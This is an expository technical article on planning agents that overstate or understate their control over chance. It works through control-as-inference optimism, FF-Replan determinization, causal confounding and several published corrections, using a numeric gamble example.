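# Agents that misjudge which variables they can influence

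## What an agent can influence and what it cannot

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions to bring about some results and avoid others, such as a person, a robot, or a chess program. Planning means working out in advance which action will do best. To plan, an agent needs a model of its situation that separates what its choice will affect from what it will not. A driver, for example, chooses when to brake but not whether the road is wet. A plan that gets this separation wrong can fail even if every other belief behind it is true.

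Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. By convention, whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, even if it is inside the agent's body. Modelers usually treat a robot's motors as part of its environment, for example, because the motors carry out commands imperfectly. The boundary depends on control rather than knowledge, so the rules of chess belong to a player's environment even though the player knows them completely.

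### One small decision

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe act, which gives a reward of −3, and a gamble, which gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9. The *expected reward* of an act is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. For the gamble this is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the safe act is better by 6, even though only the gamble can give the highest possible reward, 0.

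The agent's present choice determines whether it gambles, but not how the gamble turns out. If someone spins a wheel after the agent commits itself, chance determines the result. If a dealer has instead sealed the result in an envelope beforehand, the result is already fixed, and the agent could learn it by peeking but could not change it. The odds are still the same as far as the agent can tell, and the expected reward is still −9.

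The agent's own later choices are harder to classify, because it will make them but cannot make them now. For example, suppose the agent first reaches a door, where it can leave (reward −4) or go in and choose between the safe act and the gamble. If it will gamble with probability *q* once inside, the expected reward for going in is −3(1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or −3 − 6*q*. The agent should therefore go in if it is certain to choose the safe act, since −3 is better than −4, but leave if it will choose by tossing a fair coin, since going in is then worth −6.

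Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, compared three rules by which a learner might value such a position. The rules differ only in what the learner averages over and what it takes the best of. Here they are for the room behind the door, with π as a coin-tossing policy, *a* as an action, *o* as an outcome that the action can produce and *r* as the reward:

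| What the agent treats as its own to pick | Formula | Value of going in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing inside the room | $\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, r(o)$ | −6 |
| The action | $\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, r(o)$ | −3 |
| The action and its outcome | $\max_{a,o} r(o)$ | 0 |

Of the top two values, −6 is right for an agent that will toss a coin, and −3 is right for one that will choose sensibly once inside. If the sensible agent used −6, it would accept a loss of 4 to avoid a decision it was going to get right. The value 0 is wrong for every agent, because no policy can control where the wheel lands.

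### Seeing and setting

A settled fact can still mislead a planner through a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses a case from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. In a version with invented numbers, the pressure drops on one day in five, the barometer falls on exactly those days, and storms come on half of them and never on other days. Storms therefore come on 10% of all days.

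*Conditioning* means updating probabilities after observing something. The probability of A given B is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B. If the barometer falls with probability 0.2, and a fall and a storm occur together with probability 0.1, then the probability of a storm given a fall is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. *Intervening* means setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Someone who forces the mercury down by hand on a day picked at random will meet a storm with probability 0.1, the same as if they had left it alone. The first probability is written $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{fall})$ and the second $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{fall}))$. They differ because air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes the barometer and the storm correlate although neither affects the other. Once an observer knows the pressure, reading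 the barometer doesn't improve the forecast.

A freely chosen act does not always count as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial still correlates with storms because its setting depends on the pressure. Setting it independently of the pressure, for instance with a randomising device, would break that correlation. Agents mostly choose based on what they know, so their actions often correlate with facts that the actions have no effect on.

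*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which conditioning on the observed treatment favors the worse treatment. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give one treatment to everyone above 0.8 and another to the rest. With the model's one free parameter set to 0.2, patients recover on the first treatment if their age is below 0.4, and on the second only if it is below 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody who had the first treatment recovered, while a quarter of those who had the second did. But giving everyone the first treatment would cure 40%, and giving everyone the second would cure 20%. Age is the confounder, and a program that chose the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate would prescribe the wrong one.

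Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that what a model includes and what it leaves outside depend on the agent. For example, one physician may have a patient's DNA results that another lacks. To a program that learns by watching physicians, their prescriptions are part of the environment. I think the line between choice and circumstance is still more than a convention, and an agent can get it wrong. A toy system by Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, shows why.

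Tsiokos measures control by *empowerment*, the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can transmit to the outcome. In the toy system, an outside schedule with two settings fixes the next state, and the agent's actions have no effect. A correct model therefore gives the agent 0 bits of control, while a model that mislabels the schedule as the agent's action gives it 1 bit. Where to draw the agent's boundary depends partly on the model's purpose, but once it is drawn, whether the outcome varies with what lies inside is a matter of fact.

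The same measure applies to the choice between the safe act and the gamble. The agent has 1 bit of control, since it chooses between a certain −3 and a spin of the wheel. A model with "gamble and win" and "gamble and lose" as separate options would overstate this control as about 1.58 bits, because it would treat all three results as ones the agent can reliably choose, when the agent can't choose whether it wins.

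### The error, in both directions

An agent makes this error when it plans with a mistaken view of what its actions determine. It overestimates its influence when it treats something its actions don't determine as an option, and underestimates its influence when it treats something they do determine as fixed.

A well-known planning program went wrong in both directions, depending on its settings. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes this planner, which is designed for problems that involve chance. It converts the problem into one in which every action has a guaranteed result, finds a plan for that version, and replans whenever something unexpected happens. In one version, "all-outcomes", each possible result of an action becomes a separate action. The gamble would become two actions, one guaranteed to pay 0 and the other −10, and the planner would choose the 0. Röger and Keller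 (2018) write in their lecture *Planning and Optimization* that "the planner is allowed to choose the outcome", and they call the method "utterly optimistic". In an example from *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), FF-Replan exploited an unlikely side effect to get a ball onto a table, though the trick often failed.

The other version keeps only the most probable result of each action and deletes the rest. On a travel problem from the 2004 international planning competition, this left no route to the goal at all, and the planner failed every trial. The all-outcomes version solved every trial of the same problem. So the goal was within reach of the available actions, and the single-outcome model had ruled it out. (It got there by rounding small probabilities down to zero, so this is also a mistake about the odds. The effect on the plan is that of claiming too little.)

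Both versions planned well by the standards of the time. The single-outcome version won the 2004 competition, and the all-outcomes version, run unofficially, beat every entrant on the 2006 problems. Yoon and colleagues explain that in many of the problems the wanted result was likely anyway, and the agent could recover from a failure, for example by picking up a dropped block. The planners did badly where bad luck led to a dead end, as with blocks that explode, although the all-outcomes planner was the only one to succeed even occasionally on the 2004 version of that problem. An agent that overestimates its control over chance loses little if it can try again, which the gamble does not allow.

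Experience does not always correct an agent's misjudgment of what it can influence. Broekens and Baarslag tested their three rules on simulated learners, 5,000 for each condition, each making 5,000 moves in a small maze. One exit gave a reward of 0.2. The other gave −0.2 nine times in ten and 0.8 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. Learners that maximized over actions only did not come to prefer the gamble. Those that also maximized over outcomes came to prefer the losing exit and stuck with it through repeated losses, because their rule for updating values ignored the losses. A punishment placed just before the gamble only delayed this. With a milder rule, which gave better outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others, gambling appeared only when the gap between the common loss and the rare win was wide enough, so the error comes in degrees. Broekens and Baarslag offer this as a model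 of problem gambling. The simulations show that such a rule is enough to produce the pattern, but not that gamblers use it.

### Wrong odds and a taste for risk

An agent that takes the gamble may still be right about which variables it can influence. It may instead have the odds wrong. The gamble is the better act whenever the chance of winning exceeds 0.7, so an agent that wrongly puts the chance at 0.8 will gamble even if its reasoning is sound. The agent may also like risk or need to take it. If any loss would ruin a debtor, −3 is as bad as −10, and even a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a loss is worth taking.

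Swapping the prizes distinguishes the first of these from the error. After the swap, the rare result of the wheel gives a reward of −10 and the common one gives 0, so the gamble is now a good bet, with an expected reward of −1. The agent with the false number still thinks the rare result has a probability of 0.8, so it expects −8 and takes the safe option. An agent that counts the outcome among its choices gambles both before and after the swap, because its distortion changes with the payoffs and it always expects the result that gives 0.

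Asking for a forecast distinguishes the debtor from an agent that misjudges what it can influence. The debtor gambles despite expecting to lose nine times in ten, whereas the other agent has a plan that assumes it will win and may already have committed the winnings.

An agent's behaviour often doesn't show whether it overestimates its influence or prefers risk, and the literature describes the same behaviour in both ways. The standard example is control as inference, which conditions a probabilistic model on success and infers the actions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, finds that when outcomes depend partly on chance, the basic method assumes an unrealistic degree of control over the dynamics, and calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) traces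 the risk-seeking to the mathematical form of the objective and doesn't mention a mistaken belief. The behaviour is an error if the agent is meant to maximise expected reward, but not if it is meant to seek risk.

Policies trained to reproduce high returns can also mistake lucky outcomes for results of their own choices. Other planners misjudge their own later choices, or improve a belief when the task was to improve the world. Learning systems and people mistake correlation for influence. Evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice, disagree about whether an agent should ever choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome.

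## How planning by conditioning on success overstates control over chance

Control as inference is a way of planning that uses probabilistic inference to choose actions. The planner starts with a probabilistic model of how states and actions follow one another, assumes that the agent succeeded, and infers which actions it probably took. It then takes those actions. The method appeals to researchers largely because, by treating success as an observation, they can plan with algorithms developed over decades to infer hidden causes from observations. But success usually depends on luck as well as good choices, so assuming success makes both good luck and good choices seem more likely.

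Planning by conditioning on success has several origins. Levine's tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's path from noisy measurements could also steer certain systems. Attias's *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes their probabilities given that the agent reaches a goal within a set number of steps. Raiko's *Optimistic Inference Control* (2006) describes a method that Raiko and Attias had developed independently. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* and Kappen, Gómez and Opper's *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) reach much the same mathematics from control theory, by penalising a controller for pushing a system off its natural course. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference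 as a model of planned behavior* notes that Attias's method does not exactly maximise expected reward. Levine put these approaches into one notation in 2018.

### Turning rewards into probabilities

For every time step *t*, Levine adds an *optimality variable* $\mathcal{O}_t$ to the model. This is an artificial yes-or-no event that stands for success at that step, and its probability depends on the reward:

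$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

The probability of success at each step is the exponential of that step's reward, so a reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −3 gives it 0.05. A positive reward would give a probability above 1, but if rewards have an upper limit, the modeler can subtract that limit from every reward without changing the problem. The exponential is convenient because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the probability of succeeding at all steps is the exponential of the total reward.

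A *trajectory*, written τ, is a whole sequence of states and actions. The model also needs an *action prior*, the probability of each action before anyone supposes success. Levine makes all actions equally likely, and Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Control as Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the modeler can fold any other prior into the rewards. (The prior also distorts how the planner sees its own later choices, which is a separate error.) Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a trajectory, given success throughout:

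$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; \Big[\,p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the world moves this way if the agent takes these actions. The exponential measures how well this turns out for the agent.

Suppose first that the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action in each state has exactly one result, and that the agent knows where it starts. The bracket is then 1 for every trajectory that can happen and 0 for every one that can't, so the relative probabilities of the possible trajectories depend only on their rewards. The most probable trajectory is therefore the best plan. For example, if one route to a goal has a total reward of −1 and another has −3, the first is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, or 88% against 12% if these are the only two routes.

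A planner that samples its actions from these probabilities will still take the worse route 12% of the time. Levine shows that in a deterministic world, such a planner maximises expected reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how random its policy is. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes the entropy matter less, so the policy approaches the one that maximises expected reward alone.

When the dynamics involve chance, the bracketed term can take any value from 0 to 1. A trajectory can then rank highest because the agent chose well, or because an unlikely event brought a reward large enough to outweigh its improbability.

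### Working backward from success

To turn this into a policy, Levine computes *backward messages*, starting from the last step. The message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from *t* to the end succeeds, if the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. At the last step it is just $\exp(r(s,a))$. At earlier steps it is the probability of succeeding now, times the average probability of succeeding from wherever the agent lands:

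$$\beta_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta_{t+1}(s')$$

Here $\beta_{t+1}(s')$ is the average of the next step's messages over the actions available in *s′*, weighted by the action prior. If the prior is uniform, the planner then picks each action with probability proportional to its message, so an action that is twice as likely to lead to success is twice as likely to be picked.

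The logarithms of the messages behave like ordinary values, measured in units of reward. Writing $Q(s,a)$ for the logarithm of $\beta_t(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ for that of $\beta_t(s)$, and leaving out the time index, the recursion becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over next states under the true dynamics. If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave $r(s,a) + V(s')$, the reward now plus the value of what follows. That is the standard rule for valuing an action in a deterministic world.

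When several next states are possible, the standard rule adds the plain average of their values. The formula above exponentiates the values before averaging them, which gives high values far more weight than low ones. The result lies between the average and the maximum. Levine calls this rule "peculiar" because one very good outcome can dominate the result even when the other outcomes are likely and terrible.

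The same step changes the planner's beliefs about chance. Given success, Bayes' rule replaces the true dynamics with

$$p(s' \mid s,a,\mathcal{O}) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp V(s')}{\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\exp V(s')]}$$

These are the *optimistic dynamics*. Each possible next state gains or loses probability according to how well things can go from there. In a deterministic world, conditioning on success does no harm because the only possible next state has probability 1 before and after. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) lists this "optimistic inference" among the known problems of the approach.

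Conditioning on success also distorts an agent's beliefs about the starting state if the agent is unsure of it. Take the version of the gamble from the previous section in which a dealer has sealed the result in an envelope. The true chance that the envelope holds a win is 10%. If a planner initially treats the safe act and the gamble as equally likely, conditioning on success raises its estimate of that chance to 70% before it has chosen whether to gamble.

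Both distortions come from treating everything in the model alike. An action and the outcome of a wheel spin are both random variables with priors, and conditioning on success raises the probability of whatever values make success more likely. Toussaint presented this as an attraction of the framework, writing that there is "hardly need to distinguish between action or motor variables and state features". In his example, someone walks past an advertisement and pictures eating an ice cream. Inference then fills in everything that must happen before they eat it. That would include the walk to the shop, which the person controls, and also the shop being open, which they don't.

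### The safe act and the gamble

The safe act from the previous section gives a reward of −3, and the gamble gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9. Suppose 100,000 agents each choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which matches the uniform action prior. Each agent then succeeds with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward.

| What happens | Agents | Chance of success | Successes |
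|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act (−3) | 50,000 | 0.0498 | 2,489 |
| Gamble and win (0) | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Gamble and lose (−10) | 45,000 | 0.000045 | 2 |

Of the 7,491 successful agents, 5,002 (about 67%) gambled, so a planner that copies the successful agents gambles 67% of the time. All but two of those 5,002 agents won their gamble. A planner that conditions on success therefore assigns a 99.96% probability to the gamble paying off, when the true probability is 10%.

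This arithmetic correctly shows what successful agents probably did. But planning requires knowing how agents fare after gambling, and 45,000 of the 50,000 gamblers lost. The trajectories that the planner considers probable have an average reward of about −1.0, but its policy earns about −7.0. That is worse than the −6 it would earn by choosing with a coin toss, and much worse than what it would earn by always taking the safe act.

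Raiko suggests a check that would catch the problem. After inferring the actions, the planner drops the assumption that the goal was reached and infers the future again. If the inferred future changes a lot, the plan is unreliable. Here the chance of winning would fall from 99.96% to 10%.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, traces the difference to the order of two operations. Control as inference exponentiates each possible reward and then averages, while a planner that maximizes expected reward should average first. For the gamble, exponentiating first gives 0.1, and averaging first gives exp(−9), or about 0.00012.

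The order doesn't always matter so much. In Tolpin's example, two actions each give a reward of either 1 or 0. If their chances of giving 1 are 90% and 10%, the planner picks the better action 68.5% of the time with one order and 69.0% with the other. The possible rewards differ by only 1 for both actions, and the planner always favors the action with the higher average reward. It misjudges the gamble because the gamble's possible rewards differ by 10 and the alternative involves no chance.

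How strongly the planner favors the gamble depends on the scale of the rewards. Modelers often multiply all rewards by a constant, here called *b*, before exponentiating, and divide the resulting values by *b* afterwards. In a deterministic world, raising *b* brings the policy closer to the best one. Here are the results for the gamble:

| Multiplier *b* | Planner's value for the gamble | Chance that it gambles |
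|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.41 | 37% |
| 1 | −2.30 | 67% |
| 2 | −1.15 | 98% |
| 10 | −0.23 | almost 100% |

As *b* grows, the value approaches 0, which is what Broekens and Baarslag's most optimistic rule gives by maximising over outcomes as well as actions. As *b* shrinks, the value approaches the correct −9, but the planner also becomes indifferent to reward and its choice approaches 50/50. No multiplier *b* brings its chance of gambling below about 26%.

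When the multiplier *b* is small, the planner's value is close to the average reward plus *b*/2 times the variance, or spread, of the rewards. The planner therefore counts spread as a benefit, which economists and control theorists call risk-seeking. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) shows that the connection is exact, because the policy conditioned on success is a limiting case of a family of risk-sensitive controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) instead treats the optimism in the same formula as an artifact of exact inference.

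Gambling is a mistake when the optimality variable is just a device for representing rewards, as it normally is. Gambling would be right if the variable stood for a real event that was all the agent cared about, such as surviving the night, and the exponential gave that event's probability. The gamble would then double the agent's chance of survival, from 5% to 10%.

### Steering luck at a price

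Levine explains the optimism in another way. The planner behaves as if it could control the dynamics as well as its actions, but had to pay a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_{s'} p^*(s')\log\frac{p^*(s')}{p(s')}$$

It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they move apart. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, rewrite the exponential rule to show the penalty openly. With *p* for the true dynamics and *p\** for the optimistic ones, and with rewards left at their original scale, it becomes

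$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p^*(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

For the gamble, the imagined reward is about −0.004, since the planner still assigns a 0.04% chance to losing 10. Shifting the probability of a win from 10% to 99.96% subtracts another 2.298, which gives a total of −2.302, the same value as before. The safe act involves no chance, so its value stays at −3. The gamble therefore scores higher than the safe act, although its true expected reward is −9.

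The optimistic dynamics are the odds that maximize the total. Keeping the true odds incurs no penalty but gives the planner a total of −9. Making the win certain gives 0 − 2.3026 = −2.3026, slightly worse than the −2.3022 the planner gets by leaving a very small probability of losing.

The penalty for making an event certain is small and does not depend on how much is at stake. It is the negative logarithm of the event's probability, which is 2.3 for a one-in-ten chance and only 6.9 for one in a thousand. If losing the gamble gave −1,000 instead of −10, its true expected reward would fall to −900, but the planner would still value it at −2.30. For the same reason, the planner prefers the gamble to the safe act whenever the chance of winning is above about 5%, while an agent maximising expected reward would need more than 70%. Levine warns that such policies can have "disastrously bad outcomes",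 because an agent with even a little influence over its dynamics would use it to remove the rare catastrophes from a risky action.

Some agents can change the odds, at a cost. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the example of an agent that can bias a coin. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The coin is fair if the agent leaves it alone, and biasing it costs the divergence of the biased coin from a fair one. The agent finds the best probability of heads, 0.27, by weighting each side by the exponential of its negative cost. The expected cost of the toss is then 0.27 and the cost of the bias is 0.11, for a total of 0.38. Leaving the coin alone would cost 0.50, and guaranteeing tails would cost 0.69. The same formula misled the gambler, but it gives the right answer here because the agent can actually bias the coin and incurs the cost of doing so.

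Kappen and colleagues apply the same mathematics to stacking blocks. In their model, the system left uncontrolled makes a series of random moves, each of which shifts one block to a neighbouring place on a ring or leaves it where it is. One task is to move a tower of four blocks from the first of four places to the third within eight steps. Conditioning on the finished tower gives a sensible plan that spreads the blocks out until each place holds one, then rebuilds the tower at the third place. The first block is equally likely to go left or right, since both ways round the ring are equally good.

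The only randomness in the model is in the agent's choice of moves. Each move has a definite result, so conditioning on success changes only the probabilities of the agent's own choices. In the gamble, it also changes the probabilities of a wheel that the agent can't influence. The planner subtracts 2.30 in its calculation for a favourable spin, but this has no effect on where the wheel lands.

### A windy cliff

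Arriojas and colleagues study an agent that faces many chance events in a row as it walks through a maze toward a goal. The maze has traps that represent falling off a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, a trap −5 and the goal 0. After reaching a trap or the goal, the agent returns to the start.

Wind blows in six of the maze's squares. On each step in these squares, the wind pushes the agent left with probability 0.35, pushes it down with probability 0.35, and has no effect with probability 0.30. The agent has an accurate model of the wind.

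The rewards in this maze are multiplied by 50, which makes the optimism extreme. If a push would leave the agent one unit of reward worse off than no push, conditioning on success divides the push's relative probability by *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. In effect, the planner assumes that the wind won't blow whenever a push would lower the agent's reward.

The penalty for deciding this is tiny because it is divided by the multiplier. Counting on one calm step in a windy square adds a penalty of −log(0.3)/50, or about 0.024, while walking one extra step to avoid the wind adds 1. To save a single step, the planner would even accept a path that needed six calm steps in a row, because the penalties would total only 0.14, although the true chance of that much calm is about 0.07%.

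Arriojas and colleagues compared the agent's policy with where the agent actually ended up, and found that the agent had failed to predict how often it would fall off the cliff. A policy computed for the same maze with a correction for the optimism gave realistic predictions.

In another version of the maze experiment, the agent had to learn from data collected by an agent moving at random, so the data contained the wind's pushes at their true frequency. The first policy it learned, before any correction, still performed worse than the best available policy. More data about the wind would not have helped, because the planner distorts the odds only afterwards, when it conditions on success.

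## Corrections to the planner, and when its optimism is intended

A planner that conditions on success assigns a higher probability to good luck as well as to good choices, so it takes the gamble 67% of the time when it should nearly always choose the safe option. Researchers have corrected this both by changing the inference and by giving the planner a deliberately false model. Others think no correction is needed, because the same formula describes an agent that knows the odds and likes risk.

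### Holding the odds fixed

Levine's correction, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, stops the planner from revising its beliefs about chance. The planner still looks for a distribution over trajectories, *q*, that resembles the successful ones, but it must build *q* from the true dynamics and a policy π:

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

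Only π can vary. This is a case of *structured variational inference*, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Levine measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from the successful trajectories. The dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel, so the closest *q* is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

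This is the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, averaged over what would really happen. Solving it backward from the last step gives

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

The planner keeps the exponentials in the sum over the agent's actions, but it now takes a plain average over next states, which the agent doesn't choose.

The corrected planner assigns a *Q* of −9 to the gamble and −3 to the safe act. It gambles with probability *e*⁻⁹ / (*e*⁻⁹ + *e*⁻³), or about 0.25%, and its average reward is about −3.01. It still gambles occasionally because of the entropy term, not because it is mistaken about the wheel. If the rewards are doubled, the corrected planner gambles about six times in a million, while the uncorrected one gambles 98% of the time.

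Freezing the dynamics is not enough by itself, because the divergence also depends on which distribution it is averaged over. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes both choices. Levine's version averages over the trajectories the policy would actually produce. Always gambling then has a divergence of about 7.1, because nine in ten of its trajectories are losses, which hardly ever occur among the successes. Always playing safe has a divergence of 1.1. The reverse version averages over the successful trajectories, where losses barely count. The policy that minimizes this divergence gambles 67% of the time, the same as when the dynamics are not frozen.

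### A false model that gives the right policy

Arriojas and colleagues object that fixing the dynamics departs from exact Bayesian inference. They keep the plain conditioning and alter the model, making it pessimistic by exactly the amount that conditioning will make it optimistic. With rewards at their original scale, the altered dynamics are

$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-V(s')}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-V(s')}$$

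Conditioning on success multiplies each probability by $e^{V(s')}$, which cancels the $e^{-V(s')}$ and restores the true dynamics.

The values still need correcting. Under the altered odds, the planner's exponential average comes to −log *Z*, which is too low. Arriojas and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the reward, equal to the divergence of the true dynamics from the altered ones:

$$\delta(s,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')]+\log Z$$

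The two log *Z* terms cancel, leaving $r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_p[V(s')]$, the same rule that Levine reaches by freezing the dynamics.

In the gamble, the altered model lowers the chance of winning from one in ten to about one in 200,000. Conditioning on success brings it back to one in ten. The planner's formula gives the altered gamble a value of −9.89, and the bonus adds 0.89, for a total of −9.

Both alterations depend on *V*, which is unknown until the problem is solved. Arriojas and colleagues therefore start with the unaltered model, solve it by plain conditioning, use the resulting values to compute the alterations, and repeat until conditioning returns the true dynamics almost exactly. In a maze with randomly placed traps and wind, the final policy matched the one from value iteration, a standard exact method. The procedure can also target dynamics other than the original ones. When the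 researchers disabled the action "up" in another maze, the procedure found a policy that used the wind to reach the goal.

Arriojas and colleagues have no proof that the repeated adjustment always converges, and they tested the method only on small or discretised problems, which value iteration already solves. The method's advantage is that it lets exact-inference algorithms handle problems that involve chance.

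### A type of inference for planning

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that researchers have been using the wrong types of inference. Each of the usual types maximises the same expected score plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. They show that planning has an entropy term of its own:

| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy term |
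|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A sum over all actions and outcomes | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)$ |
| Planning | The best policy, averaging over outcomes | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over outcomes | The marginal term minus the entropy of the action sequence |
| MAP | The single most probable trajectory | 0 |

MAP stands for *maximum a posteriori*, meaning most probable given the evidence. The planning term keeps the randomness of the outcomes but leaves out the randomness of the policy, since a planner has no reason to value randomness in its own choices.

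Whichever type the planner uses, the result is an estimate of how well it can do. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the estimates always fall in this order:

$$\text{MAP},\ \text{marginal with a uniform action prior}\;\le\;\text{marginal MAP}\;\le\;\text{planning}\;\le\;\text{marginal without a prior}$$

Under deterministic dynamics, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all agree. When chance is involved, either MAP or marginal inference with a uniform prior can give the higher estimate. Marginal MAP gives the tightest lower bound on planning of the usual types of inference, but it fixes the actions in advance, so they can't depend on what happens. Suppose an agent watches a coin land and must then name the side that came up. A policy of naming the side it saw wins every time, but a fixed sequence of actions wins only half the time, so marginal MAP underestimates what the agent's later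 choices can achieve.

To see how much this matters, the researchers generated 5,000 small random problems with varying randomness in their outcomes. They approximated planning inference with value belief propagation. When outcomes were highly random, it beat every other type of inference, even those computed exactly. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because their assumptions were almost true and they involved no approximation. Another problem was designed to let the agent give up reward to reduce its need to react. Value belief propagation kept its freedom to react and earned 1, while an optimised planner based on marginal MAP gave up some of that freedom and earned 0.33.

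The team also tested planning inference on six sets of problems from the 2011 International Planning Competition. It performed about as well as the best existing methods on the four sets that were almost deterministic. It clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner on the two with more randomness, although even those were much less random than the synthetic problems where it did best.

None of this removes optimism about luck by itself. The quantity that planning inference maximises is

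$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

where *R* is the total reward and λ is a positive *risk parameter*. With λ = 1, the gamble is worth −2.30 and the safe act −3. Since planning inference puts no value on random choices, it gambles every time, which is worse than the original 67%. The 5,000 random problems could not have exposed this. They had an all-or-nothing reward at the end, and when only two totals are possible, the policy with the best chance of the higher total is best for every taste in risk.

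Planning inference recovers the expected reward only as λ approaches 0. The planner's objective includes a penalty of 1/λ times the divergence between the altered dynamics and the real ones, so a tiny λ keeps the planner from assuming much good luck. Plain conditioning has a similar setting, the multiplier on the rewards, but lowering it also makes the planner indifferent between its actions. Planning inference avoids that side effect, and in the example it always chooses the safe action when λ is below about 0.77.

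### Separate penalties for choice and chance

Bhole and colleagues give the policy and the dynamics a penalty each. In terms of rewards, their planner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{opt}_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[R-\frac{1}{\lambda_P}D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\frac{1}{\lambda_S}D(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\Big]$$

Here *D* is the divergence added up over time, ρ is a baseline policy such as a coin toss, and $\tilde p$ is the dynamics that the planner imagines. The setting $\lambda_P$ is always positive and controls how far the policy may move from the baseline. The sign of $\lambda_S$ decides what "opt" means. If it is positive, the planner imagines the most favourable dynamics it can afford, and its behaviour is risk-seeking. If it is negative, the planner imagines the least favourable, and its behaviour is risk-averse. Here are the results for the gamble when $\lambda_P$ is 1 and the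 baseline is a coin toss:

| $\lambda_S$ | Imagined chance of winning | Value of the gamble | Chance that it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | −2.30 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 23% | −8.41 | 0.44% |
| Approaching 0 | 10% | −9.00 | 0.25% |
| −0.1 | 3.9% | −9.35 | 0.17% |
| −1 | 0.0005% | −9.89 | 0.10% |

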